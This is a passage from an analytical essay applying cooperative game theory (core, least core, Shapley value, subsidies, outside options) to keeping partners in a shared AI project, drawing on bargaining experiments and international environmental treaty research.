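This argument is weaker once principals invest in being able to leave. After A's preparations, B's measured contribution falls from 20 to 12 and C's from 10 to 2, even though both do the same work in the same project as before. Their contributions fall because A and either partner could now do nearly as well without the other partner.

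A second argument for the unequal payments is that A and B would leave without them. C is better off with 25 in a project that pays A 55 than with nothing after they leave, so even someone who cares mainly about the weakest principal could accept the payments.

In *A Theory of Justice* (1971), the philosopher John Rawls denied that this kind of bargaining power has anything to do with justice, and rejected the principle "to each according to his threat advantage". He was responding to Richard Braithwaite's case of a pianist and a trumpeter who live next to each other and can practise only at the same hour. The trumpeter would rather have both of them play at once than have silence, while the pianist would prefer silence. Braithwaite's solution gave the trumpeter more evenings because a breakdown of the talks would hurt him less. Rawls objected that this solution reflects the trumpeter's stronger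 position rather than what is fair. A's ability to leave with either partner is the same kind of advantage.

Brian Barry extended the criticism in *Theories of Justice* (1989) to every theory that treats justice as a bargain for mutual advantage. Such a theory offers nothing to people the strong have no reason to cooperate with, and it gives the strong a reason to reopen the bargain whenever their position improves. In the running example, C could receive nothing if it added nothing to any coalition, however badly it needed the system. A would ask for 8 more as soon as its alternatives improved.

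In *Morals by Agreement* (1986), David Gauthier defended bargaining for mutual advantage, but argued that people's starting positions may not include gains they made by leaving others worse off than those others would have been without them. He illustrated this with masters who offer to free their slaves if the slaves go on serving them voluntarily. Once free, the former slaves have no reason to keep the agreement, since only coercion made it look attractive.

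Gauthier wrote about individuals, but his condition also separates two ways A can raise its payment. If A builds its own data centre, B and C can still make 60 together, so A may bargain with the improvement. If A blocks their chip imports and lowers their alternative to 52, they are worse off than they would be without A, so the sponsor should calculate as if BC were still worth 60. It would keep paying 55, 35 and 25, which is stable but costs 4 more than the new minimum.

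The condition can't reduce what the sponsor has to pay a principal that would actually leave. Suppose A had used stolen data to raise the values of AB and AC by 8 each. A moral calculation would exclude the 8, but A and B could still make 98 on their own and would leave if they received only 90. The moral argument wouldn't keep them in the project at 90 unless the sponsor also imposed a penalty.

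The argument from necessity also has a well-known weakness, which G. A. Cohen described in *Incentives, Inequality, and Community* (1992). A kidnapper can point out that children should be with their parents and that this child won't be unless the parents pay. Both statements may be true, but the kidnapper makes the second one true. Similarly, A could choose to stay for less than 55. The comparison is too harsh if A would only withdraw its own chips and staff, which it may have a right to do. It fits much better if A threatens to sabotage whatever B and C build next.

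The most defensible position is probably to treat a real outside option as a cost the sponsor must meet, not as a measure of what the principal deserves. The sponsor can then pay A enough to stay and spend any further money on the principals who need it most. How much A needs in practice depends on how people bargain when some have better alternatives.

### Do outside options pay when people bargain?

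Economists have often treated an outside option as something a bargainer already has, and split only what remains. Suppose two people are dividing 100 and one of them could get 30 elsewhere. She keeps 30 and gets half of the other 70, for 65 in total. In a strategic analysis, she gets 50 and her option doesn't matter, because she wouldn't leave a bargain worth 50 to collect 30. If she could get 60 elsewhere, the first method would give her 80 and the second only 60.

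In *An outside option experiment*, Binmore, Shaked and Sutton (1989) compared the two predictions in the laboratory and found that the strategic one did well. Outside options mattered mainly when a bargainer would have used them. At the minimum subsidy, every pair is indifferent between staying and leaving, so any improvement in A's options matters. If the sponsor instead paid each principal 48, which would require a subsidy of 44, the first 6 units of improvement in A's options would change nothing.

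In a later study, *A General Experiment on Bargaining in Demand Games with Outside Options* (1993), Kahn and Murnighan varied the outside options, the cost of delay, the chance that bargaining would end, and who moved first. The theory's predictions mostly failed. Players without an outside option demanded more than predicted, and those with one seemed to expect this. Behaviour still tended to change in the predicted direction when the conditions changed.

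Experiments with three people are closer to the problem here. Leng, in *An Experimental Implementation of the Core*, had students in Nanjing bargain over 150 points that all three could share, or over smaller sums that pairs could take for themselves. Anyone outside an agreement received nothing. The table shows three of the games, with each player's average payoff over all rounds:

| AB worth | AC worth | BC worth | All three agreed | A | B | C |
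|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 140 | 100 | 90 | 14% | 65.7 | 46.1 | 14.0 |
| 130 | 90 | 80 | 43% | 62.0 | 47.3 | 16.2 |
| 90 | 50 | 40 | 90% | 48.2 | 47.7 | 43.8 |

The Shapley value is (60, 55, 35) in all three games, so it doesn't reflect how much C's position depends on the strength of the pairs. In the last game, no pair could earn more on its own than its members would get from an equal split of the 150, and the players usually agreed to something close to that split. This is consistent with the strategic view of outside options.

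Like the running example, the first game has an empty core and would need a subsidy of 15 to stabilize it. The stable payments would be 75 to A, 65 to B and 25 to C. These are close to the 72.9, 62.8 and 27.4 that the players averaged when they were part of an agreement. C's overall average was 14.0 because the others left it out about half of the time. A subsidy that kept all three together would therefore help C mainly by making sure it was always included, rather than by improving its terms when it is. Compared with what the players actually earned, A would get 9 more, B 19 more and C 11 more.

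Leng also ran a version in which AC was worth 20 more and BC 20 less. A's better outside options did raise its average payment, but by 14 rather than the 20 by which its stable payment increased.

In other experiments, the strongest player took less advantage of its position. Nash, Nagel and colleagues (2012), in *The agencies method for coalition formation in experimental games*, had the same three people play repeated rounds in which they could vote to hand their bargaining power to one of them, who then divided the money. In a single round, the strong player often chose a division close to the Shapley value or the nucleolus. But over all rounds the differences between players were small, and an equal division was the best prediction for about 80 percent of groups. Players tended to vote out an agent who had been selfish.

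*The Core and the Equal Division Core in a Three-person Unstructured Bargaining* (Shinoda and Funaki, 2025) reports an experiment that used the same ten games with 360 students in Tokyo but removed the voting procedure. Anyone could make an offer at any time for five minutes, and a coalition formed when all its members accepted. In most sessions, the students had new partners in every round. All three players reached an agreement 48 percent of the time when the core was non-empty, but only 14 percent of the time when it was empty. In four of the five games with an empty core, A and B could make as much together as all three could, so they had little reason to include C.

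The remaining empty-core game resembles the running example. All three players together could make 120, A and B 100, A and C 90, and B and C 70. The nucleolus would give A, B and C 56.7, 36.7 and 26.7, and the Shapley value would give them 48.3, 38.3 and 33.3. Only 26 of 120 groups reached an agreement that included all three players, and six of those split the money equally.

Across all ten games, 367 groups included everyone. Of these, 148 divided the money equally, and another 115 gave A and B the same amount and C less. Only 73 gave A more than B and B more than C, as the theory does. The students also tended to overlook the pair BC. C often gave A a very large share to avoid being left out, when it could have done better by splitting equally with B. A weak principal may therefore get less than its outside options would justify because nobody takes those options seriously.

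Letting the students send messages to their whole group made agreements among all three more common. It also lowered A's average payoff by about 4 points and raised those of B and C by 3 to 4 points each. The partners in an AI project would talk constantly and deal with each other for years, which should favour equal division. But the students earned about 1,900 yen each, and a government bargaining over billions might be less willing to give up an advantage for the sake of good relations.

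### When strength backfires

Preparing to leave may also offend the partners. Morita and Servátka (2014) studied a seller who can invest in an outside option to improve his position against a buyer. Standard theory predicts that he gains by investing, but their results broadly supported the hypothesis that buyers who see the investment as opportunistic become less generous towards him.

Partners may also avoid someone who looks too strong. *Strength Is Still a Weakness in Coalition Formation*, a replication of older experiments, includes a study in which 52 groups of three students played landowners with four, three and two resources. A coalition needed five resources to succeed, so any two players were enough and the largest owner had no real advantage. The "strength is weakness" effect is the tendency of the two smaller owners to join forces because they expect the largest to ask for more.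 *Too Big to Prevail* finds that a strong player can also suffer when members can renegotiate the split after the coalition has formed.

An outside option can hurt its owner even when nobody resents it. In Wickelgren's model, from *The Perverse Effects of Outside Options on Strategic Delay in Bargaining*, a buyer who places a low value on a good can show this by responding slowly. If the seller can sell elsewhere, the buyer can't safely wait as long. Low-value buyers are then harder to distinguish from keen ones, so keen buyers no longer always accept the seller's offer immediately, and the seller earns less.

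A sponsor that calculates payments from the pair values would remove much of this restraint. The sponsor would pay A its extra 8 automatically, so A would no longer depend on the goodwill of B and C to get it. A subsidy could therefore create a stronger incentive to build outside options than ordinary bargaining does.

### Can a sponsor stop paying for threats?

The sponsor could base the calculation on the principals' options at a past date and pay 55, 35 and 25 whatever they build afterwards. The date has to be in the past because a future date would give everyone time to improve their options. With a past date, A would gain nothing from its preparations as long as it believed the sponsor would never give in.

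However, a freeze changes only the payments, not what the principals can do. If A has already raised the values of AB and AC by 8 each, the frozen payments leave each pair 8 short of what it could get by leaving. A fixed penalty of 8 on any pair that leaves, or an equally large natural cost of leaving, would close the gap. Otherwise the sponsor must pay more or risk losing the project.

Freezing also preserves the advantages that existed on the chosen date. Suppose C later develops a technique that adds 10 to its partnership with either A or B. Its stable payment would be 35, but it would still get only 25 under the frozen rule, so it would have reason to look for a new partner. If A's chips became obsolete instead, the sponsor would keep paying for an option that A no longer had. Reviewing the values every few years would fix both problems, but A could then prepare for the next review.

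The subsidy could instead pay principals for what they contribute to the shared project. The Shapley value is an imperfect measure of this because it also counts what they would add to coalitions that never form. If A raises the values of AB and AC by 8 each, its Shapley value rises by 2.7 even though the project earns no more. A rule based on measured inputs, such as computing hours delivered to the project, would avoid this problem.

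The sponsor also has to stop taking back the gains from improvements. Under the minimum subsidy, A gets nothing for making the full project worth 8 more. If the sponsor kept the subsidy at 15 and gave A the additional 8, A would earn as much from improving the project as from preparing to leave. The sponsor would pay 15 instead of 23. But it would need to identify who made the improvement, which is difficult when several teams work on one model. Payments for contributions would also still have to give every pair at least its outside value, so they can change what A invests in next but not the outside options it already has.

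A guaranteed floor works best for weak principals. If C could raise the value of its partnerships by 8 each, its stable payment would rise from 25 to 33. With a floor of 33.3, C has no reason to spend money on raising them. The sponsor pays about the same in either case, but the floor saves C that expense. The floor does not discourage A from strengthening its own partnerships. If A raises AB and AC by 8 each while C has its floor, A and B must receive 98 between them, and the subsidy rises from 23.3 to 31.3.

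A floor would also attract principals that have little to offer. With a floor of 30, a fourth member that added nothing to any coalition could join just for the payment and cost the sponsor 30 a year. The sponsor would have to decide who may join before announcing the floor, or limit the guarantee to principals that deliver an agreed amount of money, staff or computing time.

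## What if the value of a breakaway group is uncertain, disputed or affected by others?

The subsidy of 15 billion dollars a year depends on three estimates of what the pairs could earn, and nobody would know these figures exactly for a real AI project. The partnership of B and C might be worth anything from 50 to 70 billion a year. Each extra billion adds half a billion to the subsidy, so the sponsor would need 10 billion at the low end and 20 billion at the high end. If all three pair values could be up to 10 billion too high or too low, the subsidy could be anything from 0 to 30 billion.

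A sponsor that pays 20 doesn't need to know where BC's value lies in the range. Payments of 50, 40 and 30 to A, B and C give AB 90, AC 80 and BC 70, so no pair gains by leaving. A gets 5 less than it would with a subsidy of 15, because B and C together get 10 more and the sponsor adds only 5. A would therefore prefer a low estimate of BC's value, while B and C would prefer a high one.

It isn't always worthwhile for a sponsor to pay enough to guarantee that B and C stay. If every value between 50 and 70 is equally likely, each billion of subsidy above 10 adds 10 percentage points to the chance that they stay. A sponsor that values the project's survival at 30 or more does best by paying the full 20. One that values it at 24 does best by offering 17 and accepting a 30 percent chance that they leave.

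### Robust and stochastic cores

The robust core, which Doan and Nguyen defined in 2014, consists of percentage shares that stay stable in every scenario. Write y_i for principal i's share and ω for a scenario:

$$\sum_{i \in N} y_i = 1 \quad \text{and} \quad v_\omega(N) \sum_{i \in S} y_i \ge v_\omega(S) \ \text{ for every } S \text{ and every } \omega.$$

With a subsidy of 20, the shares 5/12, 1/3 and 1/4 pass this test for every value of BC up to 70.

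Sakr, Araldo and colleagues (2025), in *Co-Investment under Revenue Uncertainty Based on Stochastic Coalitional Game Theory*, consider this too strict for investments, which always carry some risk. They call a project stable with a probability of, for example, at least 90 percent if the same set of shares is stable in scenarios that together have that probability. In the running example, a subsidy of 19 would be enough, because it covers every value of BC up to 68.

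A looser approach requires stability only on average. BC is worth 60 on average, so a subsidy of 15 is enough if B and C must decide before they learn the true value and care only about the average. If they can decide after learning the true value, they will leave about half the time.

Sakr and colleagues apply their method to a network operator and several companies that run services on its network. These firms would together pay for computing equipment at mobile base stations and share the revenue for five years. If revenue is as expected, the core is never empty. How far revenue can stray from expectations before some group would rather leave depends largely on the smallest loss any group would suffer by leaving. The least core makes this smallest loss as large as possible.

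In the simulations, the method guaranteed a 100 percent probability of stability for companies with similar traffic, even when traffic could be anywhere from zero to twice the expected level. Adding a company with little traffic to a group of three with similar traffic lowered the guaranteed probability to zero at moderate uncertainty. The others would lose little by dropping the small company, so even modest fluctuations might give them a reason to do so. A guarantee of zero means only that the method can't rule out a breakup. With all five companies, every member still made money in each of 100 simulated runs at the highest level of uncertainty, but some might have made more in a smaller group.

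Two features of this case don't carry over well to AI. The model treats the companies' revenues as independent, but a strong new competitor would hurt all the partners in an AI project at once. The companies also settle the final division after five years, when they can tell from traffic data what each group would have earned. But partners who had stayed in an AI project would never find out what B and C could have built.

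### Why the calculation can be hard

With n principals there are 2^n − 1 coalitions, or 1,023 for ten principals. Even if a simple rule gives every coalition's value, finding the subsidy can be hard.

In one threshold game, any group with 50,000 chips can build a system worth 100. If three principals hold 50,000, 30,000 and 20,000 chips, the first can build it alone and the other two can build it together. Each side must receive 100, so the subsidy is 100. If they hold 40,000, 30,000 and 30,000 instead, any two can build it, but two separate groups can't both do so. Paying each principal 50 is then enough, and the subsidy falls to 50.

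The difference is that only the first set of holdings splits into two equal halves. Deciding whether a list of numbers splits this way is the partition problem, and no known method is always fast for long lists of large numbers. Bachrach and colleagues use this problem to prove that deciding whether a given subsidy is enough in a weighted voting game is coNP-complete. A problem is in coNP if a "no" answer always has a short proof. Here the proof is a few coalitions whose claims add up to too much, like the three pairs in the running example. A "yes" means that no coalition objects, which may be much harder to verify. "Complete" means that a fast method for this problem would yield one for every problem in coNP, and most computer scientists doubt that such a method exists.

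The difficulty disappears if the chip counts are small whole numbers. A computer can consider the principals one at a time and record, for each number of chips, the least that any group holding that many would receive. If five principals hold 180,000 chips and count them in thousands, the table has about 900 entries.

For larger chip counts, the approximate method of Bachrach and colleagues rounds payments up to multiples of a small unit, so a similar table can use payments instead of chips. The answer is never below the true subsidy. With a tolerance of 10 percent, a true subsidy of 50 gives an answer between 50 and 55. A smaller tolerance takes longer, but the time doesn't grow exponentially.

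Sometimes it is easy to find a stable division but hard to find the most that members could pay before some group left. One example is a group that shares the cost of the cheapest network connecting every member to a common source. A government would want to know this maximum before taxing the network. Zou and colleagues show that finding it is NP-hard, so no fast exact method is known, but their fast approximation reaches at least half of the maximum.

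With only a few principals, the larger burden is still estimating the values, so a sponsor might want to estimate only some of them.

### Estimating the least core from a sample

In *If You Like Shapley Then You'll Love the Core*, Yan and Procaccia (2021) developed a sampling method for problems such as paying people who supply training data. A coalition's value is the accuracy of a model trained only on its members' data. The method draws coalitions at random, measures their values and solves the least-core program for those coalitions alone. With high probability, the resulting division stays within the true least-core limit for all but a small fraction of coalitions.

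The number of samples needed grows in proportion to the number of suppliers. Halving the fraction of violations takes about four times as many samples. If small violations are acceptable everywhere, the sample needs to grow only with the logarithm of the number of suppliers. But Yan and Procaccia prove that even approximating the nucleolus can require exponentially many samples.

Satisfying all but a small fraction of coalitions is a weak guarantee for a sponsor, because one overlooked coalition can break up the project. Suppose a sample in the running example includes every coalition that could leave except AB. The program then gives C at least 60 and leaves A and B with at most 40 between them, although they could make 90 on their own. This satisfies the other five coalitions, but A and B leave. A sponsor could reduce this risk by sampling the most plausible breakaway groups more heavily,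 since the method works with any sampling probabilities. The sponsor should also add to the sample any group that has already threatened to leave.

Yan and Procaccia first tested the method by treating each feature of a dataset as a player. The datasets had 10 to 14 features, few enough to check the result against every coalition. They then ranked training examples by value, removed them in order, and measured how the model's accuracy changed. They concluded that the least core compared favourably with the Shapley value when computing power was limited.

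Benmerzoug and de Benito Delgado (2023), in *[Re] If you like Shapley, then you’ll love the core*, repeated the experiments with mixed results. They reproduced the approximation of the least core almost exactly. The method was also the best at finding the most useful examples, though on images of dogs and fish its advantage was only half a percent, which is inconclusive. Contrary to the original claim, the share of value assigned to clean data didn't rise as the rest became noisier. On emails with wrong labels, a Shapley method detected about 50 percent more of the errors than the least core did. The results depended heavily on how the researchers measured a model's performance. A sponsor would similarly have to choose whether to measure a group by its revenue, its computing power or the quality of its models.

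Later work has reduced the computation needed. *Improving Cooperative Game Theory-based Data Valuation via Data Utility Learning* (2021) proposes learning to predict the values of untested coalitions. Gemp, Mao and colleagues (2024), in *Approximating the Core via Iterative Coalition Sampling*, avoid linear programs. One of their methods starts from an equal split and a permitted excess, then checks one coalition at a time. If the coalition receives too little, the method raises its members' payments equally, then adjusts all payments to restore the total. With a permitted excess of 10 in the running example, the first check of A and B changes the equal split to about (35.6, 35.6, 28.9). Repeated checks move the split towards (50, 30, 20).

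Researchers are still comparing the least core with the Shapley value. *Rethinking Least-Core Computation in Contextual-Distractor Games* (2026) reports that its own variant of the least core beat both the Shapley value and Yan and Procaccia's version in nearly all comparisons on the same kind of task. These tests measure how well each method identifies useful data, so they don't show which one would keep data suppliers together.

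Data is also easier to value than partners in an AI project, because researchers can train a model on any subset of the data and measure the result. Yan and Procaccia contrast this with a company, where nobody can know what a particular group of employees would have achieved by itself. The same is true of partners in an AI project, so a sponsor would have to rely partly on what they say about themselves.

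### Who gains from exaggerating?

If A and B convince the sponsor that their partnership is worth 98 instead of 90, each receives 4 more, C receives 4 less, and the subsidy rises by 4. Exaggerating an outside option costs almost no money, unlike building a real one.

C has a reason to dispute the claim, so the sponsor could ask each principal about the pair it doesn't belong to. But if the principals together overstate the value of each of the three pairs by 8, each principal receives 4 more, the sponsor pays 12 more, and no principal has a reason to object.

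The sponsor could refuse to pay for a claim it doubts. A and B will stay anyway if the claim is false, but they will leave if it is true. A sponsor that values the project's survival at 55 saves 4 by refusing, but gives up 40 if it loses the project. It should therefore pay if it thinks there is more than a 10 percent chance that the claim is true. This threshold is lower for a sponsor with more at stake.

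Zou and colleagues point to cost-sharing methods in which nobody's share rises when others join. Under these methods, members can't gain by misreporting, even as a group. The methods apply to members' private information about themselves, such as how much a service is worth to them, but don't reveal what A and B could build together, which A and B may not know themselves.

For an AI project, a sponsor could at least check the main ingredients:

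| Ingredient | What the sponsor could check | What would stay hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Computing power | Chip purchases, cloud contracts, electricity use | Whether the chips would be available for a rival project |
| Staff | Who has trained large models before | Who would move to the rival project |
| Past models | Performance on the sponsor's own tests | Unreleased models and training methods |
| Future chips | Orders and export licences | What governments would allow after a break-up |

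Chips are the easiest thing to verify because they are physical and a large data centre is hard to hide. A group's chip count sets a rough upper limit on what it could train soon after leaving, but not on what the trained system would earn. The hardest thing to verify may be whether a member has already copied the shared system's parameters. A pair with a copy could skip most of the training, so its chip count would greatly understate what it could do on its own.

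A principal with a strong secret model could prove its claim by letting the sponsor test the model. The sponsor might take a refusal as a sign that the model is weak, but a government might refuse only because it wants to keep its capabilities secret from its partners. An independent tester who reported only a score would reduce this problem. Asking A and B to train a small model together would produce better evidence, but it would also give them practice for leaving.

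### When outsiders affect a group's value

A single number for AB leaves out what C does after A and B leave. A partition-function game, which Robert Thrall and William Lucas introduced in 1963, includes this by making the value of a coalition S depend on π, the way all the principals have divided into groups. The value is written v(S; π). Ten principals can divide in 115,975 ways, so the sponsor needs far more estimates than with one value per coalition.

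In the original example, A and B make 90 while C does nothing. If C instead competes with them and cuts their value to 70, the three pair values add up to 210 and the subsidy falls from 15 to 5. The stable payments to A, B and C change from (55, 35, 25) to (45, 25, 35). C's ability to compete saves the sponsor 10 and earns C another 10, while A and B lose 10 each.

This works only if A and B expect C to compete, which they might doubt if C would lose money by competing. The sponsor could make the threat credible by promising to fund C if A and B left. The promise would cost nothing unless they left, but then the sponsor would be paying for the race it had wanted to prevent.

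A race can also make leaving more attractive. If A and B expected to win it and take C's customers, their partnership might be worth 100 instead of 90, and the subsidy would rise to 20. The effect depends on how likely the departing group thinks it is to win, and a confident group may leave even if the race would make everyone poorer.

Leaving also becomes more attractive if outsiders benefit from the project's work. Suppose ten equal members together make 100. If one leaves, the other nine make 86, and the one that left gets 12 from the research and models they publish. That total of 98 is 2 less than the ten make together, but an equal share of 100 is only 10, so each member would rather be the one that leaves. Keeping them all requires paying each 12, and so a subsidy of 20, assuming that larger groups have no better reason to leave. If the other nine would give up once a member left,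 that member would get nothing and the project would need no subsidy. Countries can be tempted to stay out of environmental treaties for the same reason, because they benefit from them anyway.

The project could reduce this temptation by publishing less, but that would also withhold the benefits from countries that never had a chance to join. A sponsor might be funding the project partly to help those countries.

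### How long does an estimate last?

In AI, an outsider may soon have a similar system. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress, estimated in October 2025 that open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, trailed the best systems by about three months on average. In January 2026 it estimated that Chinese models had trailed American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, with gaps ranging from four to 14 months. These figures measure capability, not income, and an average can hide a widening gap. They still suggest that an estimate of what B and C could build might be out of date within a year.

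The values of breakaway groups can change while the required subsidy stays the same. Suppose a new open model raises the value of BC from 60 to 70, because B and C can build on it, and lowers AB from 90 to 80, because customers now have a free alternative. The pair values still add up to 230, so the subsidy is still 15, but the stable payments to A, B and C are now 45, 35 and 35. If the sponsor kept paying 55, 35 and 25, B and C would receive 60 together and could make 70 by leaving.

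The sponsor would therefore have to review the division as well as the total, probably more than once a year. Frequent reviews would give the principals more chances to exaggerate. One remedy is to tie part of the payments to a public measure, such as the performance gap between the project's system and the best open model. A principal could influence that measure by releasing a strong model of its own, but not just by making a claim.

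## Do side payments enlarge international environmental agreements?

Economists have studied payments for membership most closely in environmental treaties. A side payment to a country for joining or remaining in a treaty could outweigh the temptation to stay out and benefit from other countries' efforts. In the standard model, payments among similar countries achieve very little, but a country that cares far more than the rest can sometimes pay all of them to join. The treaties on fur seals and the ozone layer are probably the best-known cases of such payments, but they also restricted trade, so it is hard to tell how much the payments achieved.

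### Why only three countries sign

*Self-Enforcing International Environmental Agreements* (Barrett, 1994) starts from the fact that no third party can enforce a treaty between states, so the members must want to stay. *Strategies for the international protection of the environment* (Carraro and Siniscalco, 1993) uses a test that economists had devised for cartels, in which an agreement is stable if no member gains by leaving alone and no outsider gains by joining. The core is stricter in one respect, because it also lets groups leave together. But in the cartel test, a country that leaves expects the other members to go on cooperating, which makes leaving much more attractive.

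Take n identical countries. Country i's payoff is

$$bQ - \frac{c\,q_i^2}{2},$$

where Q is the total amount of pollution that all countries prevent, called abatement, and q_i is the country's own part of it. Each country values a unit of abatement at b, wherever it happens, and c sets how fast the cost rises. A country acting alone ignores the benefit to others and abates b/c. If k countries sign a treaty and maximize their joint payoff, each takes account of the benefit to all k and abates kb/c. In units of b²/c, the payoffs are then

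$$\text{signatory: } \tfrac{k^2}{2} + n - k, \qquad \text{outsider: } k^2 + n - k - \tfrac{1}{2}.$$

A signatory that leaves becomes an outsider to a treaty with k − 1 members. It stays only if this would not raise its payoff, which simplifies to

$$k^2 - 4k + 3 \le 0, \quad \text{or} \quad (k-1)(k-3) \le 0.$$

So at most three countries sign, whether the world has ten countries or 200. The table shows what it would take to keep more of them in a world of ten:

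| Signatories | Each signatory gets | It would get by leaving | Subsidy needed to keep them all | All ten countries get, before any subsidy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 11.5 | 11.5 | 0 | 143 |
| 5 | 17.5 | 21.5 | 20 | 235 |
| 8 | 34 | 51.5 | 140 | 403 |
| 10 | 50 | 81.5 | 315 | 500 |

If one of ten signatories leaves, it lowers its own abatement from 10 to 1 (in units of b/c) and saves 49.5 in costs. The other nine lower theirs only from 10 to 9. Total abatement falls from 100 to 82, so the leaver loses 18 in benefits and gains 31.5 overall. Keeping all ten in the treaty would take a subsidy of 315 on top of the 500 that the treaty is worth to them.

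Barrett also considers countries that meet repeatedly and can punish a defector by polluting more. He allows only punishments that the others would not prefer to call off. He again finds that treaties can do little when many countries share the problem.

### Who could pay the 315?

The ten members can't raise the money among themselves. Each has 50 and would need 81.5, so a transfer that satisfies one leaves another further short.

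Carraro and Siniscalco show that transfers among countries can enlarge a treaty if some of them have committed to staying in it. Suppose five of the ten have committed. In a treaty of just those five, each gets 17.5. If they pay each of the other five 31.5 to sign, all ten cooperate and the committed five keep 18.5 each. They would do better still by recruiting only three, which would leave them 23.5 each.

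Recruited countries end up much better off than the committed countries that recruit them. With all ten in the treaty, each recruit gets 81.5, and a committed country could get the same by breaking its word while the others carried on. Its commitment therefore substitutes for the enforcement that the model rules out. Petrakis and Xepapadeas (1993), in *Environmental Consciousness and Moral Hazard in International Agreements to Protect the Environment*, attribute the commitment to countries that care more about the environment, and examine when these countries can afford to pay the less concerned ones. A government might keep such a promise because its voters insist on it, but this is hard to verify in advance.

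Outsiders could also pay. With three signatories, each of the seven outsiders gets 15.5. If two of the seven joined, the remaining five would get 29.5 each and could provide the necessary subsidy of 20 by paying 4 each. Everyone would be better off, including those who pay. In *Optimal Transfers and Participation Decisions in International Environmental Agreements*, Carraro, Eyckmans and Finus (2005) combine members' money with outside funds in this way. In their climate model, suitable transfers could induce almost all countries to sign.

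Each outsider would still prefer that the other four paid. As more countries join the treaty, fewer outsiders are left to pay, and if all ten sign, nobody is left to provide the 315. A shared AI project would have an advantage here, since most of the world would be outside it.

### One country that cares much more

Transfers can do more when countries differ. Suppose there are still ten countries and c is 1, but one country values each unit of abatement at 20 and the other nine value it at 1. If all ten cooperate, each abates 29. The first country then gets 5,379.5, while each of the others gets −130.5 because it bears high costs for something it values little.

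Each of the nine would get 252.5 if it stayed out while the rest cooperated, so each needs a payment of 383 to sign, or 3,447 in total. The keen country would get 1,820 if it left, so it can make all nine payments without a sponsor and still be 112.5 better off than if it left.

The general condition, which Eyckmans and Finus (2009), in *An Almost Ideal Sharing Scheme for Coalition Games with Externalities*, call potential internal stability, compares what the members have with what they could get by leaving one at a time:

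$$\sigma(S) = \pi_S(S) - \sum_{i \in S} \pi_i(S \setminus \{i\}) \ge 0.$$

Here π_S(S) is the members' joint payoff, and π_i(S∖{i}) is what member i would get if it left and the others stayed together. Both are values in a partition-function game. If σ is positive, the joint payoff is large enough for side payments to keep every member in. If σ is negative, the members would need a subsidy of |σ| to do so. The value of σ is 112.5 in the example with one keen country and −315 for ten identical countries.

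Side payments work here only if the difference between countries is large. If the keen country valued abatement at 10 instead of 20, the members would be 517.5 short. They break even only when it values abatement at about 19. Fuentes Albero and Rubio Jorge (2008), in *Can International Environmental Cooperation Be Bought?*, solve a similar game and find that payments have no important effect if countries differ only in what abatement costs them. If countries differ in how much pollution harms them, payments can increase cooperation, and the increase grows with the difference.

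Eyckmans and Finus propose paying each member what it would get by leaving alone, plus a share of the surplus. How the surplus is divided doesn't affect which coalitions are stable. When outsiders benefit from cooperation, the scheme always stabilizes the coalition that produces the most in total among those that can pay every member what it would get by leaving. If an outsider wanted to join that coalition, the enlarged coalition could also make these payments and would produce more in total, so the original could not have been the most productive.

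In the four-player example, full cooperation is worth 17.7, but the players would need a total of 18.3 to stay. The scheme therefore produces a coalition of three, and the total payoff for all four players is 13.3, or 75.5 percent of the maximum. The best total with the Shapley value, the nucleolus or a standard bargaining rule is 8. A sponsor who added 0.7 could keep any of the four players from leaving alone and raise the total by 4.3.

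### What climate simulations find

Finus (2008), in *Game Theoretic Research on the Design of International Environmental Agreements*, reports results from a climate model with twelve world regions. Without transfers, no treaty was stable under the standard rules. With transfers, the result depended on how members divided the gains from cooperating. World welfare is in billions of dollars over 2010–2110, discounted at 2 percent:

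| Rule for sharing the gains | Members of the stable treaty | World welfare |
|---|---|---|
| No treaty | None | 1,960 |
| Larger shares for poorer regions | China, India | 2,334 |
| In proportion to GDP | EU, China | 2,942 |
| In proportion to current emissions | US, Eastern Europe, energy exporters, China | 3,418 |
| Full cooperation (not stable) | All twelve regions | 6,031 |

The best transfer rule achieved about 36 percent of the possible improvement. Rules that favoured poor regions on grounds of fairness did worse, because rich regions had to pay more than they gained from a treaty with poor ones. Finus adds that this might change if rich countries also valued the redistribution itself.

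A less ambitious treaty did slightly better. When members chose a uniform percentage cut by majority vote and could trade emission permits, one stable treaty among the US, the EU, China and India raised welfare to 3,492. Permit trading is also a form of side payment, because countries that can cut emissions cheaply earn money from selling permits. The exact figures depend on old estimates of costs and damages, and Finus recommends drawing only qualitative conclusions from such models.

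These transfers are also calculated for a single membership decision. Weikard and Dellink (2008), in *Sticks and Carrots for the Design of International Climate Agreements with Renegotiations*, find that such a rule is no longer optimal once countries can renegotiate the treaty. A country then has to consider how leaving now would affect its later terms.

### Paying countries that stay out

Members can also pay outsiders to cut emissions without asking them to join. These payments give members more abatement and cover the outsiders' costs, but Hoel and Schneider (1997), in *Incentives to Participate in an International Environmental Agreement*, show that countries that expect them have less reason to sign.

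In the model, staying out has costs unrelated to the environment, such as a damaged reputation or exclusion from trade agreements. These costs rise with the number of members, so more than three countries sign in the example even without payments. Members then offer outsiders just enough to compensate them for cutting emissions. A country that stays out avoids contributing to these payments, is compensated for its own cuts, and benefits from the cuts that members buy from other outsiders.

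| Countries in the world | Signatories without payments to outsiders | Signatories with such payments |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 9 | 6 |
| 20 | 14 | 3 |
| 100 | 54 | 3 |

Total emissions can rise as a result. If there are 100 countries and the best outcome would be to cut emissions by 60 percent, emissions are 82.2 without payments, 97.6 with them, and 99.4 if nobody cooperates. When the three remaining signatories buy a cut from an outsider, they choose a small one because they count only the benefit to themselves and that outsider, not to the other 96 countries.

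The Kyoto Protocol, the 1997 climate treaty, included side payments. Under its clean development mechanism, industrialized countries could meet part of their emissions targets by financing cuts in developing countries that had no targets. Finus considers the effect on participation hard to predict, because the mechanism benefits countries with and without targets.

Unlike unconditional sharing of an AI project's benefits, a stabilizing subsidy avoids the problem because the sponsor pays only members, and only while they stay.

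### What happens after a country leaves?

The figure of 81.5 for a lone leaver is based on the assumption that the other nine countries keep cooperating. In the 1990s, Parkash Chander and Henry Tulkens assumed the opposite. In their version of the core, the γ-core, when any group leaves, the remaining countries stop cooperating and each acts in its own interest.

In the model with ten identical countries, this assumption about the reaction to a departure reduces the subsidy the sponsor needs from 315 to zero. A country that leaves alone now gets 9.5, because everyone returns to acting separately. Even a group of nine that leaves together gets only 41.5 per member. All of these payoffs are below the 50 that each country gets under an equal division, so an equal division is in the γ-core.

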